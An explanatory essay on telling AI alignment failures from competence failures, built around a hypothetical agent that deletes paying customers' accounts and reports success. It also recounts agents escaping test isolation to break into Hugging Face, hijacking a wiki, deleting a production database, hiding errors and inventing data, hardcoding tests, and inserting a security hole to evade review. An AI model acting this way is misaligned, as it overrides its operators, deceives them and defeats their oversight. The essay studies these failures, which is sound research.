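# Alignment failures and competence failures in AI: where the line falls and how to apply it

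## What the line between misalignment and mistakes is for

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety sort many of the cases where an AI system does something the people relying on it did not want into two kinds. In an alignment failure, or misalignment, the system aimed at something other than what its operator wanted. In a competence failure, or mistake, the system aimed at what its operator wanted but did not achieve it, for lack of knowledge, skill or attention. The operator is the person or organisation whose wishes the system should carry out, and may not be the developer that trained the system or the user who types the request.

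People draw the same distinction among themselves. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to book a hotel for a visiting client, and the client ends up in a poor room an hour from the office. The assistant might have confused two streets with similar names, or might have chosen the hotel because a relative owns it. The result is equally bad for the client, and the manager can't tell from the booking alone which happened. Once she finds out, her response will depend on the cause. An assistant who confused the streets needs a map and a habit of checking addresses. Geography lessons wouldn't help an assistant who was favoring a relative and already knew where the hotel was, and more experience would only make that assistant better at justifying the choice.

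On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew the line at whether a system is trying to do what people want it to do, which he calls intent alignment. The first assistant passes that test despite the bad room. Christiano's stereotypical bad case is a system working at cross purposes to humanity, but a wrong aim can be much more modest. The second assistant bears the client no ill will but cares more about something else.

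### Different remedies

The main practical reason for sorting failures is that the two kinds call for different repairs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI and group those risks by the measures that would reduce them. Under misalignment they put cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Under mistakes they put cases where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm of that sort. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. (Their other two groups are misuse, where a user sets out to do harm, and structural risks, where no single party is at fault.)

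They recommend ordinary safety engineering against mistakes, above all testing. They also recommend making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, installing shields that verify an action is safe, and deploying in stages. Their first defence against misalignment is to improve how people judge the system's work during training. A developer has to be able to recognise bad work even when it looks good, train on those better judgements, and work out which tasks need such scrutiny. In case that fails, the second line of defence is to monitor the system and limit its access, as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

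Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They concede that this is partly because they set a very high bar for "severe", which they use to mean harm to humanity on a significant scale. Losing customer records is well below that bar, but a business that has lost them still has good reason to care about mistakes.

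The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates the two subjects in much the same way. Under reliability, it lists remedies such as letting a model look facts up in an external database, training it on deliberately difficult inputs, and piloting it in a closed environment before wider release. Under loss of control, where misalignment is the worry, it lists examining a model's internal workings, using some AI systems to oversee others, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The lists overlap a little, since monitoring an agent's tool use helps with both. An operator can therefore cut an agent's permissions on the day of an accident, before settling what kind of accident it was. The diagnosis matters afterward, when the operator decides whether to wait for a more skilled model and whether to look for the same tendency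 in the agent's other work.

A remedy for one kind of failure can also make the other worse. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on the competing meanings of "alignment", distinguish harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by "misdirected competence". Reducing hallucinations (confident false statements) clearly helps with the first kind. It also makes a system more competent, which people worried about misaligned systems may object to unless specific countermeasures come with it. Jha and colleagues make a similar point about situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test. More of it may prevent some errors, but it may also help a misaligned model underperform on purpose when evaluators measure its abilities. They argue that this trade-off could happen and leave the question of how often it does to later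 experiments.

Developers already use the line to decide what a risk assessment covers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse from its threat model. It divides the remaining risk into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Under a scheme like this, an assessor who wrongly labels an incident an honest mistake removes it from the assessment that should have covered it.

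Some conduct fits neither label well. Anthropic observed that Mythos Preview could sometimes take "concerning actions" to get round obstacles to finishing a task. It was doing the task its user had given it, but by means nobody wanted. Shah and colleagues warn that their categories can overlap and don't cover every case, and that many real cases will be mixtures.

### Different prospects

A mistake comes from something the system lacks, so mistakes should become rarer as systems improve, and they largely have. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, found that hallucinations and many other failures had generally become less likely, although systems still often made mistakes on more complex tasks.

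Greater skill can correct mistakes, but a more skilled system pursues a wrong aim more effectively and may hide it better. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviours that their training accidentally rewards. If an operator takes a wrong aim for a mistake and waits for the next model to fix it, that model may be worse.

The contrast is imperfect because people give more capable systems bigger jobs. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, and still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors, and people used it with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountaineering, in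 which a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice. The seasoned guide's aims are good, so the comparison also applies to honest mistakes, which do more damage on a harder mountain. Waiting for a better model is a sound response to mistakes only if the operator does not then give that model work in which mistakes can do more damage.

### How a language-model agent gets its skills and aims

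Most of these systems are built on large language models, and nobody writes an aim into such a model by hand. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, known as weights, determine what it does. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and has it repeatedly predict what comes next. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, holds a great deal of information about the world and about how people write, but it is not yet much use as an assistant.

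In post-training, the developer may first train the model on examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a grade, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the grade reflects the preferences of people who have judged the model's answers, and sometimes it comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

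An agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a database. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it plans and carries out the steps with little or no help.

The weak point in this procedure is the grade, which can only reflect what the grader can check, so work that merely looks as if it meets the goal may score the same as work that does. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems trained on people's feedback learned to persuade human judges that their answers were right, although the answers were right no more often than before. Anthropic's list of ways training can produce misalignment includes the example of a model that learns to hardcode tests. Such a model writes a program that returns the answers the tests expect without solving the underlying problem, and it keeps doing so in real use.

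Other routes on Anthropic's list are harder to spot in the training data. A model may keep a bad pattern from pretraining that later training did not suppress enough, or it may generalise wrongly from examples that each looked harmless. The same process also produces ordinary incompetence, for example where training material was sparse. Training therefore shapes a model's skills and aims together, in one set of weights, and developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

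### The case of the deleted accounts

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to remove old test accounts from its database. The agent deletes 1,200 accounts, 300 of which belong to paying customers, and reports that the clean-up is complete.

The company is the operator, and it has to deal with both the deletion of the 300 customer accounts and a report that gave no hint of it. These failures need separate verdicts, because either could be innocent without the other. If the agent thought all 1,200 were test accounts, it made a mistake and then honestly reported what it believed it had done. But it could also have deleted the customer accounts by mistake, noticed afterwards, and reported success anyway. Then the deletion is still a competence failure, but the report looks much more like what the assistant with the brother did. The failures would also need different fixes. A check that blocks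 the deletion of any account with recent payments would have protected the customer accounts, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent from leaving bad news out of its reports.

A real incident of this type happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports, based on the founder's account, that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider. The provider's system allowed that command to wipe the backups, so part of the damage had nothing to do with the agent's aims or skill. The outage lasted 30 hours.

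"Goes rogue" suggests an agent with plans of its own. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, the agent deleted the data "mistakenly" after misinterpreting a routine task. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated. The two phrases give opposite explanations of the same event, and both are compatible with the lost database, the nine-second deletion and the outage.

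### The order of the questions

Anyone judging the deleted accounts, or a real case like them, first has to choose a definition of misalignment, because the same facts can count as misalignment under one definition and as a mistake under another. The next step is to settle what would have been better, since only then can one test whether the agent could have done it. What the agent knew comes last, because it matters little if the agent could not have acted on the knowledge.

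1. What did the operator want, and should the system have asked? The company said "old test accounts". If its own records listed the 300 customers as test accounts, much of the fault lies with the company. If the records were unclear, the agent's failure may have been that it went ahead without checking.

2. Could the system have done better? An agent that cannot tell a customer from a test account, however carefully anyone instructs it, has made a mistake. If the same agent sorts such accounts correctly when someone tests it, lack of skill no longer explains the deletion.

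3. Did the system know? This question arises twice, once for the moment of deletion and once for the moment of the report, and the answers may differ.

4. What do its errors have in common? If the company could run the same job a hundred times on copies of the database, the agent might lose different accounts each time, or the same 300. Its false reports might err in both directions, or they might always make the work look better than it was.

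## The intent definition of alignment

The intent definition goes back to Christiano's essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition is narrower than many others.

The definition concerns motives and leaves knowledge and ability aside. Christiano has in mind a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Teaching that assistant more about H would make for a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because the assistant was already trying. He lists four errors that an aligned system can still make, and each has a counterpart in the case of the deleted accounts:

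- It may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what H wants at that moment. The clean-up agent might read "old test accounts" as every account that nobody has logged into for a year.
- It may not know enough about the world to foresee a side effect. The agent might be unaware that deleting an account also cancels a subscription.
- It may not know enough about H to see that a side effect is bad. The agent might expect the deletion to erase old invoices and assume that the company has no use for them.
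- It may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. The nearest equivalent here is an agent that hands part of the job to a second agent, which turns out to care about something else.

He also allows moral and psychological errors, which raise problems of their own.

Alignment means avoiding a difference between a system's preferences and its operator's, which is separate from keeping the system away from anything it could damage. Christiano had earlier called his subject the "AI control problem", a term that covers any way of coping with such a difference, including locking the system in a secure box.

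The definition also doesn't specify why the system is trying. A contractor who wants the fee and a friend who wants the same outcome as the person they are helping both qualify, although the contractor may stop trying if the payments stop.

### De dicto and de re

"Trying to do what H wants" can mean two things, which Christiano distinguishes using the philosophical terms de dicto and de re. The de dicto reading is that A aims at whatever H wants, under that description. The de re reading is that H wants some particular thing and A aims at that thing.

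In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants in the de dicto sense, since it aims to satisfy H's preferences. It fails the de re reading because the specific thing it is trying to do, buy apples, is not what H wants. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he considers A aligned but mistaken about what H prefers.

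A can also be trying to do what H wants de re but not de dicto. Suppose A has a fixed drive to fetch oranges, and H happens to want oranges. A is trying to do the thing H wants, but not because H wants it, and it would still fetch oranges if H asked for pears.

Whether the agent was misaligned when it deleted the accounts can depend on the reading. Suppose it sincerely believed that the 300 customer accounts were test accounts. On the de dicto reading, it was trying to do what the company wanted but was wrong about which accounts that covered. On the de re reading, it was misaligned because it was trying to delete 300 accounts that the company wanted to keep. Two people could agree on every fact in the logs and still disagree about whether the agent was misaligned, so anyone who uses the word in an incident report should say which reading they mean.

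An aligned system in Christiano's sense also tries to stop and ask when H would want it to, and it can misjudge when that is.

### Where the definition is vague

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He expects it to correspond to some more precise concept, but thinks this may not become clear until researchers have made significant progress.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what a system is "trying" to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system is trying to get whatever its training process rewarded, and he compares this with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. Similarly, a developer who rewarded an agent for tidy databases can't infer from the reward alone that the agent is trying to keep databases tidy, or that it is trying to get the reward.

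He considers "what H wants" even more problematic. He later explained that he means an idealised version of H's wishes, which is hard to define, and not just whatever H would say on the spot. The company's instruction did not mention customers, but the company clearly wanted to keep them. Cases are harder when H has never thought about the matter or would change their mind on learning more.

The definition may not apply at very low levels of capability. Christiano says it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if it can't recognise or communicate with H. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a program that recognises handwritten digits, which is useful without "trying" to help anyone. In the same discussion, Shah judged that probably all systems based on deep learning were still too weak for it to be coherent to talk about their motivation. The definition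 applies much more plausibly to an agent that reads an instruction, plans a series of database commands and writes a report to the person who gave it the instruction.

Christiano's wording on AXRP three years later lacks this exception, so taken literally it would class the digit recogniser as misaligned. The 2018 version is better for judging failures because it allows for systems that have no meaningful aims.

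### Motivation and competence

Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind safety paper that sets mistakes aside, restated Christiano's idea in a comment on the essay. He used it to divide the work of building AI that does what people want into two parts. The first is to build a system that is trying to do what they want, and the second is to make it competent enough to succeed. He called this the motivation-competence decomposition.

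Researchers had been dividing the work differently. They first defined the behaviour they wanted, typically as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Then they looked for a way to build a system that optimises this function, meaning that the system gets the highest score it can. Shah called this the definition-optimisation decomposition.

If the company took the second approach to its database, it would need an exact rule for which accounts the agent may delete, such as "no login for twelve months", and an agent that applied the rule perfectly. If some customers pay once a year and never log in, the agent would delete all their accounts while following the rule correctly. On the first approach, the company would want an agent that treats the rule as evidence of what the company wants. Such an agent might still delete a few customers' accounts, but a recent payment would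 give it a reason to stop.

Shah used this sort of contrast to argue that the definition-optimisation approach is fragile. If the definition is even slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser may find the outcomes where the definition and people's wishes differ most, and the result can be very bad. He suggested that slightly worse motivation might not matter much, and that incompetence would probably cause small problems. He was also encouraged that people already seem to manage the motivation part. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to work out the best possible behaviour for his goals.

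For the same reasons, Christiano treated motivation as the urgent part. A system that is trying to do what people want could still make mistakes, but he thought it was much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He noted an exception, the last of the errors his definition permits, in which a well-meaning system builds a successor that is not well-meaning.

He admitted that the approach was informal and that researchers had done little work on it, whereas definition-optimisation could draw on the mathematics of utility functions. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, also doubted that well-meant mistakes would stay small, because a capable system that reasons well from a false premise could carry out a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for its user. In her example, a system becomes convinced that it is in a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence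 and therefore takes an irreversible step. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said it would be quite surprising. Kosoy answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the harm is great and a solution would take a long time to find.

Christiano had made a similar argument from urgency for the narrow definition in his essay. He said broader definitions include many subproblems that are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. When the researcher Wei Dai objected that some of the excluded problems, such as helping people understand their own values, are urgent too, Christiano replied that he shouldn't have written that sentence. He thought definitions were a bad way to set research priorities, and said it wasn't obvious that alignment mattered more than the other problems.

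The definition does not depend on the argument that motivation is the more urgent problem for humanity. That argument has no bearing on whether a particular agent meant to delete a customer's record, and an honest mistake can harm a company more than anything else that happens to it that year.

Dai raised another difficulty that matters more for judging incidents, because many agents consist of several parts. In the example, a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person is connected to a superintelligent machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks something that sets the machine working towards a destructive end. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

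Shah said that the imitation had good motives but lacked competence, and that the combined system had no single motivation to judge. Christiano thought that the answering machine was not aligned on questions of that kind, and that the combined system was not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask them. On Shah's view, an investigator has to say which component they are judging. Christiano's view treats alignment as a property of a system in a given situation, so the clean-up agent could be aligned while it deletes and misaligned while it reports.

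### The objection from wrongly inferred preferences

Kosoy's main objection concerns systems that work out what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's choices, infers the reward function that best explains them, and then acts to get as much of that reward as possible. (A reward function, like a utility function, gives scores to outcomes.)

To get from choices to rewards, the system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people are noisily rational: they tend to pick what they value more, with some random slips. For a choice between two options A and B with rewards R(A) and R(B), the standard formula is

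P(person picks A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, the person picks the option with the higher reward almost every time.

Suppose a man who wants to quit smoking buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten and nicotine gum on the tenth. With β set to 1, the formula implies that he values the cigarettes more than the gum by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. The formula treats each purchase as a result of his values or of random error, so it cannot represent a craving he wants to be rid of. If the system shopped for him based on this estimate, it would keep buying cigarettes.

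This assumption has been useful in practice. Anca Dragan's talk *Optimized Misalignment* describes researchers learning a reward function from people's choices between two options, a method later known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dragan calls the assumption of noisy rationality "completely wrong" but says it can be useful.

Kosoy asked what the intent definition implies when such assumptions are inadequate and the system infers an entirely wrong reward function. One could call the system aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is, or misaligned, because it is optimising something unrelated to the user. Since both descriptions fit the same program doing the same things, Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on how we interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

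She gave another example. Suppose a designer puts a symbol into a system called "true reward", which by definition stands for whatever the user truly wants, and has the system maximise it. The system's aim is then perfect de dicto, and anything bad it does is an innocent mistake. But unless the designer also builds in some specific assumptions about what the true reward is like, having this aim places no limit on the system's behaviour.

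Shah replied that the system as Kosoy described it was not intent aligned, though he could see the fuzziness. He accepted that the verdict depends on interpretation, but thought that in most cases it would be fairly clear to someone with all the information. He added that an interpretation can still be good evidence of whether a system is safe. It seemed especially clear to him that the system was not corrigible, meaning that it would not accept correction.

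He didn't spell out why, but the smoker's case suggests a reason. One version of the shopping system learns its reward function from a month of receipts and then stops learning. When the man says he wants to quit, its behaviour doesn't change, because it no longer learns from evidence about him. A second version treats its reward function as a guess about what he wants and revises it when he speaks up. The second version is recognisably trying to do what he wants, in a way that the first is not. If correction changes what a system does, that is some evidence that the system is aiming at the operator's wishes, and an investigator can check this without settling what "trying" means.

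But accepting correction is an imperfect substitute for the right aim. Kosoy objected that Shah was in effect adding a second condition, which concedes that intent alignment is not enough. She added that the meaning of "corrigible" was not clear to her either. The second shopping system may also fail. If it assumes that purchases reveal what people want and that words are mostly noise, it will keep buying cigarettes after the man says he wants to quit. It is still learning from him, but its false assumptions about people also determine how it interprets his correction.

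Christiano's view of corrigibility also limits Shah's reply. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment, but not the reverse. He gave the example of an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values but takes power away from him in the short term because doing so lets it expand faster or protect him better. He would call that system aligned but not corrigible. On his account, then, a system that resists correction may still have the right aim.

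Dai had also asked Christiano how badly a system could misread its user before it no longer counted as trying to do what the user wants. Christiano answered that no system will know every relevant fact about people's preferences, so every usable definition has to tolerate some errors. He said that nobody had yet given a convincing account of how many, and that there may be no sharp line between success and failure. His one clear case of misalignment was an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, because it keeps the plan secret knowing that people don't want it carried out. He conceded that a system could in principle do even that by mistake, while trying to do what people want.

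Kosoy is right that the definition alone does not classify every system. Her "true reward" example also shows that a system's stated aim is no evidence of its actual aim, whether it is stated in the design documents or by the agent itself. But most concepts with borderline cases also have clear ones, and the replies contain two useful signs for telling them apart. A system that changes course when the operator corrects it is probably aiming at what the operator wants, and one that hides what it knows the operator would object to probably isn't. The unresolved cases are mainly those in which the operator's wishes seem to have had no effect on the system.

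### The two failures in the deleted-accounts case

The same two events, the deletion of 300 customers and the report of success, could have happened in several ways. The verdicts below use the de dicto reading.

| Failure | What the agent was doing | Verdict under the intent definition |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It took all 1,200 for test accounts. | Mistake |
| Deletion | It thought the company wanted every inactive account gone, customers included. | Mistake about what the company wanted |
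| Deletion | It realised that some were customers whom the company would want to keep, and deleted them to get the job finished. | Misalignment |
| Deletion | It repeated a routine that had earned high grades in training, and the company's wishes played no part. | Unclear; this is Kosoy's problem |
| Report | It believed that the clean-up had gone as planned. | Honest report of a mistake |
| Report | It knew about the customers but thought the company wanted only a one-line confirmation. | Mistake, if the belief was sincere |
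| Report | It knew about the customers and left them out so that the work would look complete. | Misalignment |

The company can't distinguish these cases using only the deletion and the report. To classify the deletion, it needs to know what it wanted, how the agent interpreted the instruction, and whether the agent had any sign that the 300 accounts belonged to customers. If the agent had such a sign, the company also needs to know why the agent deleted them anyway. The company can learn something by telling the agent that accounts with recent payments belong to customers and running the job again on a copy of the database. If the agent now spares those accounts, it was at least open to learning what the company wanted. If it deletes them again, it either can't use the information or doesn't act on it, and the company would have to find out which.

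How to judge the report depends more on what the agent knew. Leaving out the customers is concealment only if the agent knew about them by the time it wrote. If it did, the omission is innocent only if the agent believed that the company would not care to hear about 300 lost customers. That is possible, since an aligned system can be wrong about what its operator wants. But an agent that could do the clean-up would very probably know better, so the company should ask for some evidence that it held this belief before accepting the excuse.

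## Other definitions and how they sort the same failures

The intent definition requires the company to find out what its agent was trying to do. Researchers and developers have also classified failures by what the system knew, what goals it has, what it did, or what the outcome was. These definitions mostly agree about a system that lies to its operator, but they disagree about many less dramatic failures.

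### What the system knew

Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their power-grid agent did not do so knowingly, so they count its failure as a mistake. They use "knowingly" broadly. According to a footnote, it covers a system with an "instinctive" bias, one that makes no attempt to hide the harm, and even one that training has taught to "honestly believe" that its developers are wrong and some harmful action is good.

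Their more precise definition refers to reasons instead of knowledge. An output is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads it from the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

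Suppose the 300 customers had joined on a free trial, the database still listed them as test accounts, and only the sales team knew that they now paid. Deleting them would be a mistake, because the reason for the harm was outside the agent. Suppose instead that training had rewarded quick clean-ups and left the agent with a habit of not checking payments. Shah and colleagues would count the deletion as misalignment, because the reason for the harm would come from the agent's training, even if the agent never considered the customers. Under the intent definition, it would still be a mistake, as long as the agent was trying to do the job the company wanted.

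Shah and colleagues define misalignment this broadly for a practical reason. Their goal is informed oversight, in which the people checking a system know everything that it "knew" when it produced an output. If those people also always judge the output correctly, they will catch every misaligned output, including those caused by a bias the system can't describe. They won't catch a newly designed chemical that turns out to be destructive in a way that neither they nor the system could foresee. Shah and colleagues classify such cases as mistakes.

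The drawback is that a lack of skill is also a fact about the system. One of their examples of a mistake is an AI system that took a sarcastic text seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. If a probe could find signs inside the model that the text was sarcastic, the cause would seem to be intrinsic, and the same suggestion would count as misalignment. Someone who sees only the suggestion can't tell whether it was a mistake or misalignment.

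Where their categories overlap, they would apply the remedies for both. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the developer's computers is a case of both misuse and misalignment. Another reason they set mistakes aside is that defences built to stop an adversary should also stop an accident. But they say a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm in two settings: research in which the system produces a dangerous technology without detecting that it has done so, and military use, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks.

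This definition also refers to the developer's intent, which may differ from the operator's. If a developer trained the clean-up agent to move customers' files to the developer's own paid storage, the agent would be doing what its developer intended when it moved them against the company's wishes.

### What goals it has

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions. This description is close to Christiano's intent definition, but a system that merely repeats a routine from training may fail his test without having a conflicting goal.

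A conflicting goal can exist before it does any damage. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding system that earns rewards based on how many of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program) are deployed. It learns the goal of getting its changes deployed rather than writing good code. At first it writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more permissions and less supervision, it slips in a security hole that lets it deploy code without oversight. For anyone worried about losing control of such a system, the label "misaligned" is most useful before the system gets those permissions.

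But nobody can see a goal directly. While reviewers check everything, this system's work may look much like the work of a system whose goal is to write good code.

### How things turned out

Under outcome alignment, a system is aligned if it achieves what people want, regardless of what it knew or was aiming at. By this standard, the deletion of 300 paying customers was misaligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling for a broader, consequence-based sense of misalignment that includes harm to society and the combined effects of many systems.

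This view is nearly useless for diagnosis, because mistakes and wrong aims both produce bad results. It is still understandable. The customers want their accounts back and don't care what the agent intended, and an operator choosing between two agents should care a great deal about which one gets the job done.

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also argues that misalignment risks becoming "a catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test if people infer it from bad outcomes. Part of the trouble is that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an accident, someone can always pick the meaning that makes the result unintended. A system can also be aligned and still do harm by accident, or be misaligned without doing any.

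Großmann illustrates this with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Suppose an AI system had invented it in 2000. Given what people knew and wanted then, the invention might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, judging by consequences could mean calling the system misaligned decades afterwards, although nothing about it had changed. Großmann points to negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable at the time. He wants AI judged the same way, against an intention or other target fixed in advance.

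He is right about hindsight, but fixing the target in advance can't require the operator to write everything down. The company clearly wanted to keep its paying customers before the accident, even if it never said so. The rule should exclude wishes that the company formed only after seeing the result. If it discovered a month later that it needed some of the 900 real test accounts for an audit, it could regret losing them, but it couldn't call the agent misaligned for deleting them.

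### What it did

Behavioural definitions count certain kinds of conduct as misalignment, whatever the cause. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy on which incidents it would disclose. It defines misalignment broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, counts cases in a similar way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions; some agents had broken out of test environments and others had fabricated results. Großmann groups the two definitions together because both apply whether or not any harm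 follows.

Much of this effort stems from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on systems that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the models got round this isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It had at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

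A definition based on harm or security breaches can miss the smaller events that come before a large one. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes an earlier episode in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it did not amount to a security incident, and that it would develop criteria for unauthorised activity short of a breach. A behavioural definition counts the hijacking even if it harmed no one.

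The other advantage is that people can apply such a definition quickly and check each other's work. If the company has a list of the tables its agent may change and a log of the tables it changed, two investigators should reach the same verdict without discussing what the agent wanted. This also meets Großmann's demand, since the company wrote the list beforehand. According to Gulf News, OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days, which would be difficult if OpenAI first had to establish a motive.

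"Deceptive" is harder to apply than "unauthorised", which can be a question about permissions, because it depends partly on what the system knew. OpenAI had unusually direct evidence in one of its cases. When a job is too long for a model to process at once, the model writes itself a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that during training many copies of GPT‑5.6 Sol put instructions in these summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. Some were instructions to invent missing historical data without disclosing it. Few agents leave such clear evidence, so investigators usually have to establish what the system knew by other means.

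A behavioural definition leaves out why an agent failed, which would help in choosing a remedy. An agent that misread its permissions gets the same label as one that understood and ignored them, although clearer permissions would help only with the misreading. OpenAI's tools show how easily these failures can be grouped together. According to its documentation page *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent "is properly interpreting the user's instructions", but the intent definition counts a sincere misinterpretation as a mistake. OpenAI adds that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions.

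The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face attack as well as their actions. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. This reasoning makes it very unlikely that the agent misunderstood the rules, which the break-in alone could not have shown.

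A behavioural definition is therefore a good way to decide which incidents to investigate, but it isn't enough to judge them, because the company still won't know whether to rewrite its instructions or stop trusting the agent.

### Five failures under four definitions

The table applies each definition as literally as possible to five short cases.

| Failure | Knowing harm (Shah and colleagues) | Outcome | Conflicting goal | Behavioural (OpenAI's broad wording) |
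|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest misunderstanding: an agent takes "test accounts" to include trial accounts and deletes them, and nobody had told it that some of those customers now pay. | Mistake | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Misaligned |
| Known wrong answer: an agent confidently tells the company that a backup is complete, knowing that it isn't, and the company loses data. | Misaligned | Misaligned | Probably misaligned | Misaligned |
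| Unnoticed habit: a system for assessing loans marks down applicants from a minority group and is not aware of doing so. | Misaligned | Misaligned | Probably not misaligned | Misaligned, if its instructions were to treat applicants equally |
| Harmless unauthorised act: an agent opens a folder it has no permission to open, finds nothing, and does its job properly. | Not misaligned | Not misaligned | Unclear | Misaligned |
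| Wrong aim, no harm: a coding agent only wants its changes accepted, but strict reviewers make it write good code. | Not misaligned yet | Not misaligned | Misaligned | Not misaligned |

Definitions based on the system's internals classify the honest misunderstanding differently from those based on outcomes or behaviour. It is an alignment failure under the outcome definition because the company lost customers, and under the behavioural definition because deleting their accounts was inconsistent with what the company had asked for. Under the other two definitions, it is a competence failure because the agent lacked a piece of information. A narrower behavioural definition, limited to breaking explicit permissions, might also not count it as an alignment failure, since the agent had permission to delete test accounts and misjudged which accounts those were.

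The definitions nearly agree only on the case where the agent gives an answer it knows is wrong, and Shah and colleagues use a similar case as their example of misalignment. The "probably" is there because knowing that an answer is false doesn't show what the agent wanted. It might have wanted to look successful, or it might have believed, oddly, that the company preferred reassurance to the truth.

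Shah and colleagues include biased loan decisions in their list of misalignment scenarios. They would look for a part of the model that changes its assessment according to the applicant's group, and it wouldn't matter that the system couldn't report this. Someone looking for a conflicting goal may find none, because a system can treat a group unfairly without aiming to. Judging the system by its behaviour takes more evidence here than in other cases, because any single refusal may look reasonable and the pattern shows up only across many decisions.

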